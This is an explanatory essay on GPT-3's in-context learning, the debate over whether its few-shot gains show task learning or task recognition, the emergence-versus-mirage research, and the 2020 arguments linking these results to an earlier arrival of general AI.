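# GPT-3's few-shot learning as evidence of general ability

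## What GPT-3 was and how it was tested

GPT-3 is a language model, a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. The AI company OpenAI announced it in May 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported that GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and do sums when given only an instruction or a few solved examples in its input, without being retrained for any of these tasks. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

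Readers have disagreed about whether GPT-3 learned something new from the examples or whether they only showed which of its existing skills the user wanted. Learning an unfamiliar task from a handful of examples would show a more general ability than picking the right one from a very large stock of known tasks.

### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are short strings of characters. GPT-3 used the same tokens as GPT-2, which OpenAI had released the year before. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced GPT-2, describes the method for dividing text into tokens. Frequent words get their own token, while rare words break into several pieces, down to single bytes if necessary, so a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens can represent any string.

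For each position in a text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. The probability of a whole text of n tokens is the product of these:

p(text) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The model writes by repeatedly picking a likely token and adding it to the text. The prompt is the text the user supplies at the start.

The parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network that determine these probabilities, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. Pretraining sets them. The training program runs the network on a passage, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually came next, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make those tokens more probable. Each round of adjustments is a gradient update. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer for each prediction is the next token in the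 passage.

Radford and colleagues guessed that a large enough model trained to predict the next word would learn to translate as a by-product. They reasoned that a general system has to estimate p(output | input, task), since the same input calls for different outputs under different tasks, and that ordinary language can express the task as well as the input. Web pages are full of tasks that people carry out in passing. For example, GPT-2's training text included a news item that quoted a Canadian politician in French and then gave the English. A model that could recognise such a passage as translation, and translate, would predict the English better.

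### The cost of fine-tuning

The standard method before 2020 was to pretrain a model and then fine-tune it. Fine-tuning trains the model further on labelled examples of one task, which changes its parameters. A labelled example is an input with its correct output, such as a question with its answer.

Fine-tuning took a lot of labeled examples. In *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence*, Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned two pretrained models, BERT and ELMo, on answering questions about Wikipedia passages (a dataset called SQuAD) and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Both models needed roughly 40,000 examples to come near their best scores. Pretraining still helped, as a network with BERT's architecture and no pretraining scored 14.9 out of 100 on SQuAD, compared with BERT's 86.5.

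The resulting skill was also narrow. The BERT model that scored 86.5 on SQuAD scored 35.6 on TriviaQA, another question-answering dataset, and its SQuAD performance dropped quickly when Yogatama and colleagues trained it on a second task. They concluded that learning a dataset is very different from learning a task. But after training on several other labelled datasets, most of them in question-and-answer form, BERT scored 62.9 on SQuAD before seeing any SQuAD examples. They compared this to learning what question answering is.

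Brown and colleagues gave three reasons for moving away from fine-tuning. Collecting a large labelled dataset for every new task is expensive, and for tasks like critiquing a short story it is hard to do at all. A large model trained on a narrow dataset can exploit accidental patterns in it, so a "human-level" score may exaggerate what the model can do. And people usually need only a sentence of instruction or a couple of examples to make a reasonable attempt at a new task. Radford and colleagues had made the same complaint more bluntly, calling the systems of the day "narrow experts" rather than "competent generalists".

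### Eight models of one design

GPT-2 was OpenAI's first serious attempt to have a model perform tasks without fine-tuning. It had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes getting it to answer questions, summarize and translate "simply by prompting the trained model in the right way". The results were mostly poor. GPT-2 correctly answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions that people had typed into a search engine.

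Brown and colleagues hypothesized that the same approach would work better at a larger scale. To test this, they trained eight models of different sizes and named the largest GPT-3. It had about ten times as many parameters as any earlier language model of the ordinary "dense" kind.

| Parameters | Layers | Units per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 12 | 768 |
| 350 million | 24 | 1,024 |
| 760 million | 24 | 1,536 |
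| 1.3 billion | 24 | 2,048 |
| 2.7 billion | 32 | 2,560 |
| 6.7 billion | 32 | 4,096 |
| 13 billion | 40 | 5,140 |
| 175 billion | 96 | 12,288 |

All eight models share GPT-2's architecture, the transformer, in which each layer combines information from different positions in the text. The one notable change is that some layers draw only on nearby tokens. All eight trained on 300 billion tokens and have a context window (the most text the model can take into account at once) of 2,048 tokens, twice GPT-2's. The larger models used bigger batches of text and smaller parameter updates, and they needed more computation for the same text, so size wasn't the only difference. Still, the comparison comes close to varying size alone over a 1,400-fold range, which is why the growth of few-shot scores with size could become an argument in its own right.

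Filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, made up 60% of GPT-3's training mix. The rest came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, two collections of books, and English Wikipedia. About 93% of the text was English by word count.

### One task, three prompts

Take translation from French to English. In zero-shot testing the prompt contains an instruction and no solved example. For translation, Brown and colleagues phrased the instruction as a question, so that with an invented sentence the prompt would read:

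`Q: What is the English translation of Ma sœur habite à Lyon. A:`

One-shot testing adds a single solved example. Here the layout was a sentence, an equals sign and its translation:

```
La porte est ouverte. = The door is open.
Ma sœur habite à Lyon. =
```

Few-shot testing is the same with more examples:

```
La porte est ouverte. = The door is open.
Il pleut depuis ce matin. = It has been raining since this morning.
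Je n'ai pas faim. = I'm not hungry.
Ma sœur habite à Lyon. =
```

In all three cases the model simply continues the text, and the continuation that earns a good mark is "My sister lives in Lyon."

The zero-shot translation prompt names the task and the language, while the one-shot and few-shot prompts contain neither "translation" nor "English". A rise in the translation score from zero-shot to few-shot therefore combines the effects of adding examples and changing the wording. For other tasks, such as unscrambling words, the instruction stayed in place and examples were added to it.

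Fine-tuning would train the model on thousands of the same kind of sentence pairs, updating its parameters. The model would then be better at French and possibly worse at other things, and it would need no examples in its prompt. Few-shot testing leaves the parameters unchanged, so the model retains nothing from the examples once the prompt is removed. Brown and colleagues left fine-tuning GPT-3 to future work because they were interested in performance without task-specific training.

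"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" uses the term "in-context learning" for any improvement at a task that comes from the contents of the prompt while the parameters stay fixed. The term leaves open how the improvement happens. Radford and colleagues had already done something similar with GPT-2. They put pairs of English and French sentences, joined by equals signs, before the sentence they wanted translated, to help the model "infer that this is the desired task". They called this "zero-shot" because no parameters changed, but it was few-shot by the 2020 paper's definitions.

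K is the number of solved examples in the prompt. The context window limits K. Its 2,048 tokens have room for about ten examples of 200 tokens each, or a hundred of 20, so K was typically between 10 and 100, depending on the task. Translation used 64 pairs and word unscrambling used 100 examples. Two reading-comprehension tests used only 5 because their long passages take up most of the space. For each test question, the testers drew the K examples at random, usually from the task's training set.

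More examples in the prompt usually helped, but not always. When a task had a separate set of labelled questions, Brown and colleagues used it to try several values of K, the number of examples, and then used the best one for the final test. "Few-shot" therefore slightly understates how much labelled data was used, because choosing K relied on answers that never appeared in the prompt.

For multiple-choice questions, the testers computed the probability GPT-3 gave to each option, usually adjusted for length, and counted the option that scored highest as its answer. For open-ended tasks such as translation, they had GPT-3 generate a high-probability continuation and compared it with a reference answer.

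Because GPT-3 was trained on much of the web, its training text could include test questions or answers, a problem called contamination. Brown and colleagues tried to filter out such overlaps before training, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. They instead flagged test items that shared a 13-word sequence with the training text, or that appeared there in full if shorter, and rescored GPT-3 on the rest. Most scores barely changed. They marked results on two benchmarks with asterisks and withheld results on several others that were almost entirely in the training text.

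The check for copies of test items in the training data gives reasonable evidence that GPT-3 wasn't reciting answers. It gives little evidence about whether GPT-3 learned anything from the examples in the prompt, because the training data could still have included practice at the same kind of task. A model could train on a million French sentences with their translations and still pass the check, as long as none of those sentences were in the test.

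### What the authors left open

Brown and colleagues explain in a footnote to their introduction that they use "meta-learning" (learning to learn) to mean that the model builds up skills during pretraining and then draws on them when it processes a particular prompt. They write that their terms should "remain agnostic" on whether the model learns new tasks from scratch at that moment or recognises patterns from its training. The paper's title calls language models "few-shot learners" in this same sense, so it doesn't claim that they learn new tasks from scratch.

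Task location, which some papers call task recognition, means using the prompt to identify which already learned task the user wants. Task learning means using the examples to work out an input-output rule that the model did not already have. Researchers still use this distinction. *Beyond Prediction* (2026), a study of which parts of a rule models recover from examples, draws on earlier work that separates the two. Researchers are also still studying how an instruction and a set of examples combine. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026), for instance, measures this using artificial tasks.

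The limitations section of the GPT-3 paper returns to the question and treats it as a matter of degree. Brown and colleagues describe a spectrum with four marks on it, which the French example can illustrate:

- The training text contained examples just like those in the test, say French sentences followed by an equals sign and the English.
- It contained the same task in a different format, such as French quotations with a translation in brackets, and the model recognises the task in its new dress.
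- The model has a general skill and adapts it to a particular style, as when someone who can already translate works out from the examples that the client wants short, literal versions.
- The model learns the skill from nothing.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" says that the extent to which GPT-3 learns a new task from its prompt, rather than recognizing one from training, may vary from task to task. It says translation "clearly must be learned during pretraining", which seems right, since 64 sentence pairs don't contain enough French to translate a 65th. It describes unscrambling words and using made-up words after reading a definition as especially likely to be learned from the prompt. This was a judgement about which tasks the training text was unlikely to contain. The paper's main measurements, of how scores changed with model size and the number of examples (K), could not confirm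 it, because a score can rise with more examples whether the model is learning a new rule or getting better at identifying which known rule applies.

They also doubted that the distinction is sharp for people, since it isn't clear how much humans learn from scratch and how much they carry over from earlier demonstrations. Even on the more modest reading, they thought, a model that organised a wide variety of tasks during pretraining and then identified the right one from a prompt would be an advance on the systems that needed 40,000 labels.

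## Meta-learning and the growing benefit of examples in larger models

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, involves two nested loops. In the outer loop, a slow training process runs over many tasks and changes a system's parameters. In the inner loop, the resulting system adapts to one task from a small amount of data. Training counts as meta-learning if it makes the system better at adapting, not only better at the tasks it practised.

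Researchers were building such systems on purpose well before GPT-3. A common exercise uses Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. The training program shows the network a few characters, each with an arbitrary label, and then asks it to label a new drawing of one of them. It adjusts the parameters according to the answer, deals out fresh characters with fresh labels, and repeats. In symbols, it looks for the parameters θ that minimise

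average over tasks T of error_T( adapt(θ, examples of T) )

where error_T counts mistakes on questions outside the examples. Because the labels change every round, the network can't answer reliably without using the examples. Researchers then test it on characters they kept out of training, so a good score shows that it learned something from the examples.

Brown and colleagues use "meta-learning" more loosely. Their outer loop is ordinary pretraining, which only trains the model to predict the next token, with no explicit tasks and no adaptation step. Their inner loop is whatever happens while the trained model processes a single prompt. The two senses are related because web text contains many runs of similar items, such as lists of capitals or pages of solved sums. A model that picks up the pattern of a list will predict its next entry better. Brown and colleagues describe the tasks as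 implicit in the pretraining data, but nobody chose those tasks or set some aside for testing, the way researchers did with the Omniglot characters.

Readers have often missed this difference. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who works in natural language processing and had criticised the GPT-3 paper in the week it came out, wrote in *larger language models may disappoint you* (nost, 2021) that the paper's definition of meta-learning comes down to "any mechanism that makes more 'shots' work better". This is a fair summary. Under that definition, "larger models are better meta-learners" means only that their scores improve more when the prompt contains examples.

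### Scores by model size and number of examples

The error of language models in predicting text falls smoothly as they grow, and Brown and colleagues thought it plausible that in-context learning would improve in the same way. Their most striking evidence comes from an artificial task in which the model has to remove random symbols from a word. With invented items, a prompt would look like this:

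```
b.r!i/d g-e = bridge
l?a;n.t e!r,n = lantern
h/a r.v!e?s t =
```

Brown and colleagues plotted accuracy against K, the number of examples, for models of several sizes, with and without an instruction describing the task. Accuracy rose with K, more steeply in the larger models, and the instruction also helped. The full-size GPT-3 solved 8% of the items with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred. They call this case particularly striking, but say that the same trends hold for most of the tasks they tried.

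"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" includes a graph of the average score on all 42 of its benchmarks that report accuracy, plotted against model size. The zero-shot average rose steadily with size and the few-shot average rose faster, so the gap between them widened. The graph's caption describes this as "demonstrating that larger models are more proficient at in-context learning". The main text more cautiously describes the growing gap as "perhaps suggesting" that larger models are better meta-learners, and says the average "should not be seen as a rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself".

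The warning is needed, because the benefit of examples varied enormously between tasks. These are scores for the 175-billion-parameter model:

| Benchmark | What the model must do | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol removal | Recover a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| WebQuestions | Answer factual questions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
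| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| QuAC | Answer questions in a dialogue about a text | 41.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| RACE (high school) | Take a reading exam | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 |
| Winograd | Work out what a pronoun refers to | 88.3 | 89.7 | 88.6 |
| ARC (Challenge) | Answer school science questions | 51.4 | 53.2 | 51.5 |

(QuAC's score measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the reference answer. The others are percentages correct.)

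Examples raise GPT-3's scores in the table by between 0.1 and 59 points. The TriviaQA result did the most for GPT-3's reputation. Without access to documents, GPT-3 scored 71.2% with examples and no fine-tuning, while T5, a fine-tuned 11-billion-parameter model, scored 50.1%. But GPT-3 already scored 64.3% with no examples, so most of its lead came from what it had learned in pretraining.

The best-known comparison between GPT-3 and fine-tuned models used SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. With 32 examples per task, GPT-3 averaged 71.8, against 69.0 for BERT-Large, which was fine-tuned on about 125,000 examples. The best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. When Brown and colleagues varied the number of examples, GPT-3 needed fewer than eight per task to pass BERT-Large. That crossing point is approximate because they scored GPT-3 on the development set for this analysis, while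 BERT-Large's score came from the test set.

GPT-3 did no better than chance on one of the eight SuperGLUE tasks. It scored 49.4% on Word in Context (WiC), which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. It did nearly as badly on Adversarial NLI (ANLI), which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Every smaller model scored around 33%, the rate expected from guessing, and only the largest did noticeably better, on the third and last round of questions. On the reading tests RACE and QuAC, GPT-3 was far behind fine-tuned systems, and the examples made little difference. On QuAC it scored 13 points below even an ELMo baseline. Brown and colleagues noticed that several of the tasks GPT-3 did poorly on involved comparing two sentences.

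### What a growing gap can and cannot show

The natural reading of the 42-benchmark graph is that larger models learn more from each example. Some arithmetic shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose a model answers correctly only if it works out which task the user wants and then performs it, so that

score = r × c

where r is the chance that the model takes the prompt as the intended task, and c is its chance of being right when it does. Let a small model have c = 0.2 and a large one c = 0.8. Now suppose that examples affect the two models identically, raising r from 0.5 to 1, and leave c alone. The small model goes from 10% to 20%, and the large one from 40% to 80%. The gap has grown from 10 points to 40, although neither model learned any part of the task from the examples and the large model was no better than the small one at using them.

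The gap can also shrink as models improve. If the large model could already identify the task nine times out of ten without examples, adding them would raise its accuracy from 72% to 80%, a smaller gain than the small model's. So the size of the gap depends on how well a model performs the task, recognises it from the instruction, and uses examples.

Nost argued that when a bigger model does better on a few-shot test, people conclude that it got better at the task and overlook the possibility that it "got better at guessing which task I mean!" Bigger models probably improve at both, and the score doesn't show how much each improvement contributed.

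The paper's results give this explanation some support. Examples raised GPT-3's score on WebQuestions, a test of factual knowledge, by 27 points, even though they didn't contain the answers to the questions that followed. Brown and colleagues suggested that GPT-3 was adapting to an unfamiliar style of question or answer, which would mean the examples helped by showing it what kind of answer was expected.

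LAMBADA is an even clearer case. Without examples, a model may continue the passage in any sensible way, but the test accepts only one final word. The few-shot prompts turned each passage into a fill-in-the-blank question. With this format, the smallest model's accuracy fell by almost 20 points and the largest model's rose by about 10, so the benefit of examples grew with size. But the examples mainly showed the form of the answer. The models always did worse with one example in this format than with none, and Brown and colleagues guessed that they need several "to recognize the pattern".

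Symbol removal is harder to explain this way, since accuracy kept rising with K even when an instruction had already described the task. This isn't decisive, though, because a model would also improve gradually if each example made some of many candidate tasks less likely.

The SuperGLUE curve raises the opposite problem, since it hardly climbs. Nostalgebraist (2020), in *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, pointed out that the score jumps with the first example and is then "a pretty flat line". He concluded that there was little progressive learning within a prompt, and complained that the graph had no error bars. Brown and colleagues described the same stretch of the curve more favourably, equating the gain from one example to eight with the gain that a version of BERT-Large got from about 500,000 additional training examples on other tasks. Both descriptions can be true if the additional training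 did little for BERT. A large gain from the first example and small gains after it are roughly what one would expect if the first example settles most of the uncertainty about the format, but an average over eight very different tasks can't establish that.

### Sudden abilities

Averages over many tasks also hide how individual scores change with model size. Scores on TriviaQA rose smoothly, while scores on ANLI didn't improve until the largest model. If abilities can appear suddenly, extrapolating from small models will miss them, and a failure at one size is weak evidence that the next size will fail too.

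*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave this pattern its usual name, emergence. It calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Scores stay near chance up to some model size and then rise well above it. The paper's main examples are few-shot tests. GPT-3 began to get three-digit sums right at 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models of 70 to 280 billion did much better.

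WiC turned out to be one of these cases. Brown and colleagues had suspected that GPT-3's left-to-right design was to blame for its failure and proposed building a model that reads in both directions. Wei and colleagues report that PaLM, a Google model with the same basic design, rose above chance at 540 billion parameters. Size was enough after all, at least with PaLM's training. (Nost thought that the prompts for WiC had also been poor.)

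*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. For example, a model might get credit for a sum with a four-digit answer only if every digit is right. If its chance of getting each digit right is p, and errors in different digits are independent, its chance of getting credit is p⁴.

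| Accuracy per digit | Chance that all four are right | Average number of digits right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.06 | 2.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.41 | 3.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 3.8 |

Per-digit accuracy rises by 0.30 from the first row to the second and by 0.15 from the second to the third, but the all-or-nothing score rises slightly more in the second step than in the first. A model with a per-digit accuracy of only 0.2 would get about one sum in 600 entirely right, so it would probably score zero on a test of a hundred questions.

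Schaeffer and colleagues say that the formula is an approximation, since digits aren't independent and a missed carry can spoil several at once. They tested its predictions on four models of the GPT-3 family, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition with two examples in the prompt. When they scored answers as all-or-nothing, accuracy on the longer answers showed the familiar jump with model size. The improvement looked smooth when they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct the answer. They also generated more test questions and found that even the small models got some problems entirely right, at rates above chance.

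Multiple-choice tests need a different argument, because the answer is one letter long. Their threshold comes from counting only the option to which the model gives the highest probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general form: if Z is a model's underlying score and the test records only whether Z exceeds a cutoff τ, the pass rate P(Z > τ) can rise sharply while Z rises gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues found this in LaMDA, another Google model. Its jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which penalises a model according to how far its probabilities are from the right answer. They also found that over 92% of a list of reported emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a suite of more than 200 tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing measures.

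"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) says that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but it does not deny that such abilities could exist. Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that exact-match scoring can disguise steady progress. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they had found that small models were assigning more probability to the right answers while their scores stayed near chance. The 2023 paper added the quantitative prediction and the rescoring.

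### Jumps that survive a gradual measure

One reply is that token edit distance measures the wrong thing. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 is off by 7,000 but, by their count, only one edit away from the correct answer. They also object that one of the smooth-looking graphs uses a logarithmic axis, and that the accuracy it plots rises from under 10% to nearly 100% between the second-largest model and the largest. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar problem with unscrambling words, where edit distance barely distinguished easy questions from hard ones and tracked exact-match accuracy poorly.

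These objections are right about what users want, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. They weaken the claim about prediction less. If digit accuracy improves steadily, someone tracking it could have predicted the jump in fully correct answers, even if the partly correct ones were useless. But the arithmetic data cover only four models, with none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so they can't show much about the shape of any curve.

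The stronger replies find jumps under measures that give partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam set, C-Eval, throughout training. Performance stayed flat until the model's error in predicting text fell below a certain level, then rose sharply. This happened with accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score. Berti and colleagues describe work by Gu and others (2025), who mixed invented biographies into web text and found sharp transitions in how much models memorised, again on a continuous measure.

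Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that draws on both positions. Developers usually train one model of each size. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small models per size, identical except for their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit addition. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some models succeeding, others failing, and few in between. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous error measure. As size increased, the proportion of models in the successful cluster changed gradually. A researcher who trained one model per size could therefore see either a sudden jump or a gradual improvement, depending on the seeds.

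They found the same split in real language models, the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, after scrambling the final layers and retraining each model with 80 different seeds. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the retraining text, some copies of the smaller model scored near zero and others scored 25% or more. Random guessing gives 25%, so the clusters differed mainly in whether the models had learned to answer with one of the offered letters. A benchmark score can therefore rise suddenly because a model has learned to follow the answer format.

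Some of GPT-3's jumps between 13 and 175 billion parameters may therefore be partly luck, since OpenAI reported one model of each size. Sun and Wang (2025), as summarised by Berti and colleagues, compared thousands of public models and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. This is what one would expect if pooling many training runs averages out the individual jumps, but pooling models with different designs and training data could also blur transitions that would be sharp within one family.

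By late 2026, two extreme views had failed to hold up: that all emergence is a mirage, and that none of it is. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all. It leaves open which jumps reflect a real change in the model's mechanisms. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) also rejects both views.

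Part of what emerges in larger models may be the ability to use examples. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lu and others (2023) tested four model families, including GPT-3, on 22 tasks. Without examples in the prompt, the models did little better than chance on all but two tasks, and the sudden improvements with size disappeared. The exceptions were a test of knowledge about Hinduism and a test of grammar with nonsense words. Lu and colleagues concluded that the supposed emergent abilities came from in-context learning combined with memory and knowledge of language. Berti and colleagues doubt that this applies to more recent models, which are far better at reasoning tasks.

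Experiments on much smaller models give more direct evidence that size helps models use their prompts. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested whether models could continue a sequence of numbers that had already appeared once in the prompt. They used Pythia, a family of public models with saved copies from throughout training, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each. The probability of the right number stayed very low for a long time, then jumped between one saved copy and the next. Since that probability is a continuous measure, all-or-nothing scoring can't have produced the jump. Some seeds of the smallest models never made this jump, but all ten did at 160 and 410 million parameters, and larger models made it earlier on average. The comparison doesn't require subtracting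 a zero-shot score from a few-shot one, because a model can't predict which numbers come next without using the prompt. However, copying a sequence is much simpler than working out a rule from examples, and the largest of these models is about one four-hundredth the size of GPT-3.

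## The 2020 argument from few-shot results to general AI arriving sooner

The GPT-3 paper contains no forecast about general AI. Within weeks, though, some readers were treating its results as a reason to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner than they had before. Definitions of AGI varied, but in 2020 people mostly meant a machine that could reason about as broadly as a person without separate training for each task. The argument runs as follows:

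1. GPT-3 does many tasks that nobody specifically trained it to do.
2. It does them by adapting to the prompt.
3. Nobody designed this adaptation. It came with scale.
4. More scale will bring more of it.
5. Flexible adaptation is a central part of general intelligence.

So AGI may come sooner, and by simpler means, than most people expected.

People who made this argument usually stated some of its steps and assumed the rest. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, a later, sceptical post, discusses the closely related idea that larger language models with a few simple additions could become dangerous. It describes this idea as "in the water" among AI safety researchers, though its author had not seen it defended in detail anywhere.

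### A wide range of tasks

The philosopher David Chalmers wrote that GPT-3 was "showing hints of general intelligence", and he put most weight on the variety of things it could do. His comments appeared in *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*, by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues, which collected nine philosophers' first reactions in the summer of 2020. Earlier AI systems had done well in single domains such as games, while GPT-3 could play some chess and Go, write programs from informal instructions and pick up tasks from a few examples. As a graduate student, Chalmers had worked in a lab that used letter puzzles to test machine intelligence (if abc becomes abd, what does iijjkk become?). His fellow student Melanie Mitchell had spent years writing a program called Copycat to solve them. When she tried the puzzles on GPT-3, it did reasonably well without any training for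 them, though not as well as Copycat.

Amanda Askell, then a research scientist at OpenAI, compared fine-tuning to cramming for one exam, which can leave a student worse prepared for the others. She wrote that GPT-3 "can wander into a series of exam rooms" and do pretty well in each after looking at the instructions and some sample questions. She also said GPT-3 was far from human level on most tasks.

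Sceptics questioned the novelty and quality of these performances more than their variety. According to nostalgebraist, GPT-2 had already shown that one language model could attempt almost anything, and GPT-3 was "just a bigger GPT-2". Cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the quality. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published in MIT Technology Review, they doubted that GPT-3 was an important step toward AGI.

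Marcus and Davis (2020) gave GPT-3 the beginnings of short stories that call for everyday knowledge. In one, a thirsty person with a bad cold has poured a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer with stained trousers owns a clean and stylish bathing suit, and GPT-3 had the lawyer wear it to court. It also suggested getting a wide table through a doorway by cutting the door in half with a table saw. OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access to the model, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the prompts for them. Marcus and Davis published the results of all 157 tests in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. Most of the tests used two settings, one that always picks the most probable continuation and one that allows some randomness.

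These failures are good evidence that GPT-3's output was unreliable, which matters if general intelligence includes being right about ordinary things. They are weaker evidence about few-shot learning, because none of the prompts in the magazine article includes a solved example for GPT-3 to learn from. Scoring a story also takes some judgment, since a strange continuation isn't always a mistaken one.

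### Two meanings of adaptation

The argument only works if "adaptation" means the same thing in the second premise as in the fifth. If it means task location, or picking a known task out of a large stock, the GPT-3 results support the second premise well, because examples plainly changed what the model did. But that isn't what most people have in mind when they call adaptation central to intelligence. If it means task learning, or working out a new rule, the fifth premise is much more plausible, but the few-shot scores don't establish the second.

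Most optimists took the more ambitious reading. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who had experimented heavily with GPT-2, wrote the most influential of the enthusiastic responses, *The Scaling Hypothesis*. He wrote that GPT-3 had learned how to "learn new tasks from a few examples", while GPT-2 had only learned how to do common language tasks. He suggested that the parts of the network that combine information across the prompt act as "fast weights", temporary settings that adapt the network to one prompt, roughly as training adapts it by changing its parameters.

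Rohin Shah reached a similar view in issue 102 of the *Alignment Newsletter*, his weekly summary of AI safety research. People had long been quietly suggesting that ordinary training on diverse enough tasks would produce a general ability to reason and adapt quickly, and he considered GPT-3 a powerful demonstration of this. But GPT-3's addition tests used 50 solved sums, and he found it hard to see why a system that could reason would need so many to work out that it should add. Still, larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given score, so Shah inferred that some general reasoning ability was growing with size, even if nobody knew how it worked.

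That inference has the same problem as the one drawn from the widening gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores. A larger model may reach a given score with fewer examples because it is better at the task, even if it gets no more out of each example.

Askell had started to doubt that generalising to a new task and combining things already seen in training were easy to tell apart, and asked, "Is there even a meaningful difference between these two behaviors?" She had invented a language called Roish and given GPT-3 a short task in it, and GPT-3 produced output that followed the pattern. Roish could hardly have been in GPT-3's training data, but many patterns of the same kind were.

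If Askell is right, the argument is weakened less than it first seems, because a model that could handle any new task by recombining old patterns would be as useful as one that learned each task afresh. The argument then depends on how unfamiliar a task can be before recombination fails. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that models like GPT can't get more than a couple of steps of inference away from the concepts that people commonly use in the training text. Someone can accept Askell's doubt and still disagree with Byrnes about where the limit lies. Tests on tasks at different distances from the training text could in principle settle that disagreement, but a test with one invented language can't, especially since Askell showed only one output.

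Another complaint about the second premise was that the user does some of the adapting. *Alignment Newsletter #152* later described this work as "prompt programming", in which the user designs an input whose most likely continuation would involve doing the task. Marcus and Davis had got the right answer about the juice by rewriting the story as a multiple-choice question, with an introduction explaining that some mixtures are dangerous and others are fine. They wrote that an optimist would take this to mean that GPT-3 had the knowledge all along, but replied that "you have no way of knowing in advance" which wording will work. If someone who already knows the answer keeps rewording the question until GPT-3 gets it right, part of the credit belongs to that person. This objection is weaker for the scores in the GPT-3 paper, where the testers chose a prompt layout and then used it for a whole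 set of questions.

### An ability nobody designed

Gwern thought the main lesson of GPT-3 was that meta-learning appeared "despite GPT not being designed for meta-learning in any way". Researchers had been building special training procedures to get this ability, like the one with handwritten characters described earlier. If a plain network can also gain it by learning to predict a lot of text, it might gain other abilities that seem to need clever design in the same way. He called such gains the blessings of scale.

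He suggested that this could happen because a large network can represent many ways of predicting the same text, and training gradually favours those that predict best without becoming too complicated. Early in training, for example, the easiest way to predict the answers to sums is to memorise them, and a table of tens of thousands of memorised sums takes no more room in the network than a general procedure for adding. But the web contains far more sums than that, and the table has to keep growing to hold them. Training therefore eventually favours the procedure, which stays the same size and also works on sums the model has never seen.

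Gwern then applied the same reasoning to tasks. Web text contains a huge number of small, slightly different tasks. Learning them one at a time becomes as wasteful as memorising sums, so training eventually favours a general method of learning whatever task the preceding text contains. He thought GPT-2 was too small to learn this method, or hadn't trained for long enough on enough data, but that GPT-3 had learned it.

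He supported this with cases from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Game-playing agents trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels individually and got worse at others. Agents trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen. A robot hand called Dactyl, trained on millions of randomly varied simulations, learned to probe its surroundings and adjust to them each time it ran. Matthew Botvinick, a DeepMind researcher whose group had come across meta-learning by accident, said that when a system has a memory and trains on a series of related tasks, "you can't avoid this happening".

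The cases make it plausible that varied training can produce adaptation without anyone designing it, but they don't show which kind of adaptation GPT-3 has. A model that reads text full of slightly different tasks will also predict better if it gets good at task location, which means recognizing which task is under way.

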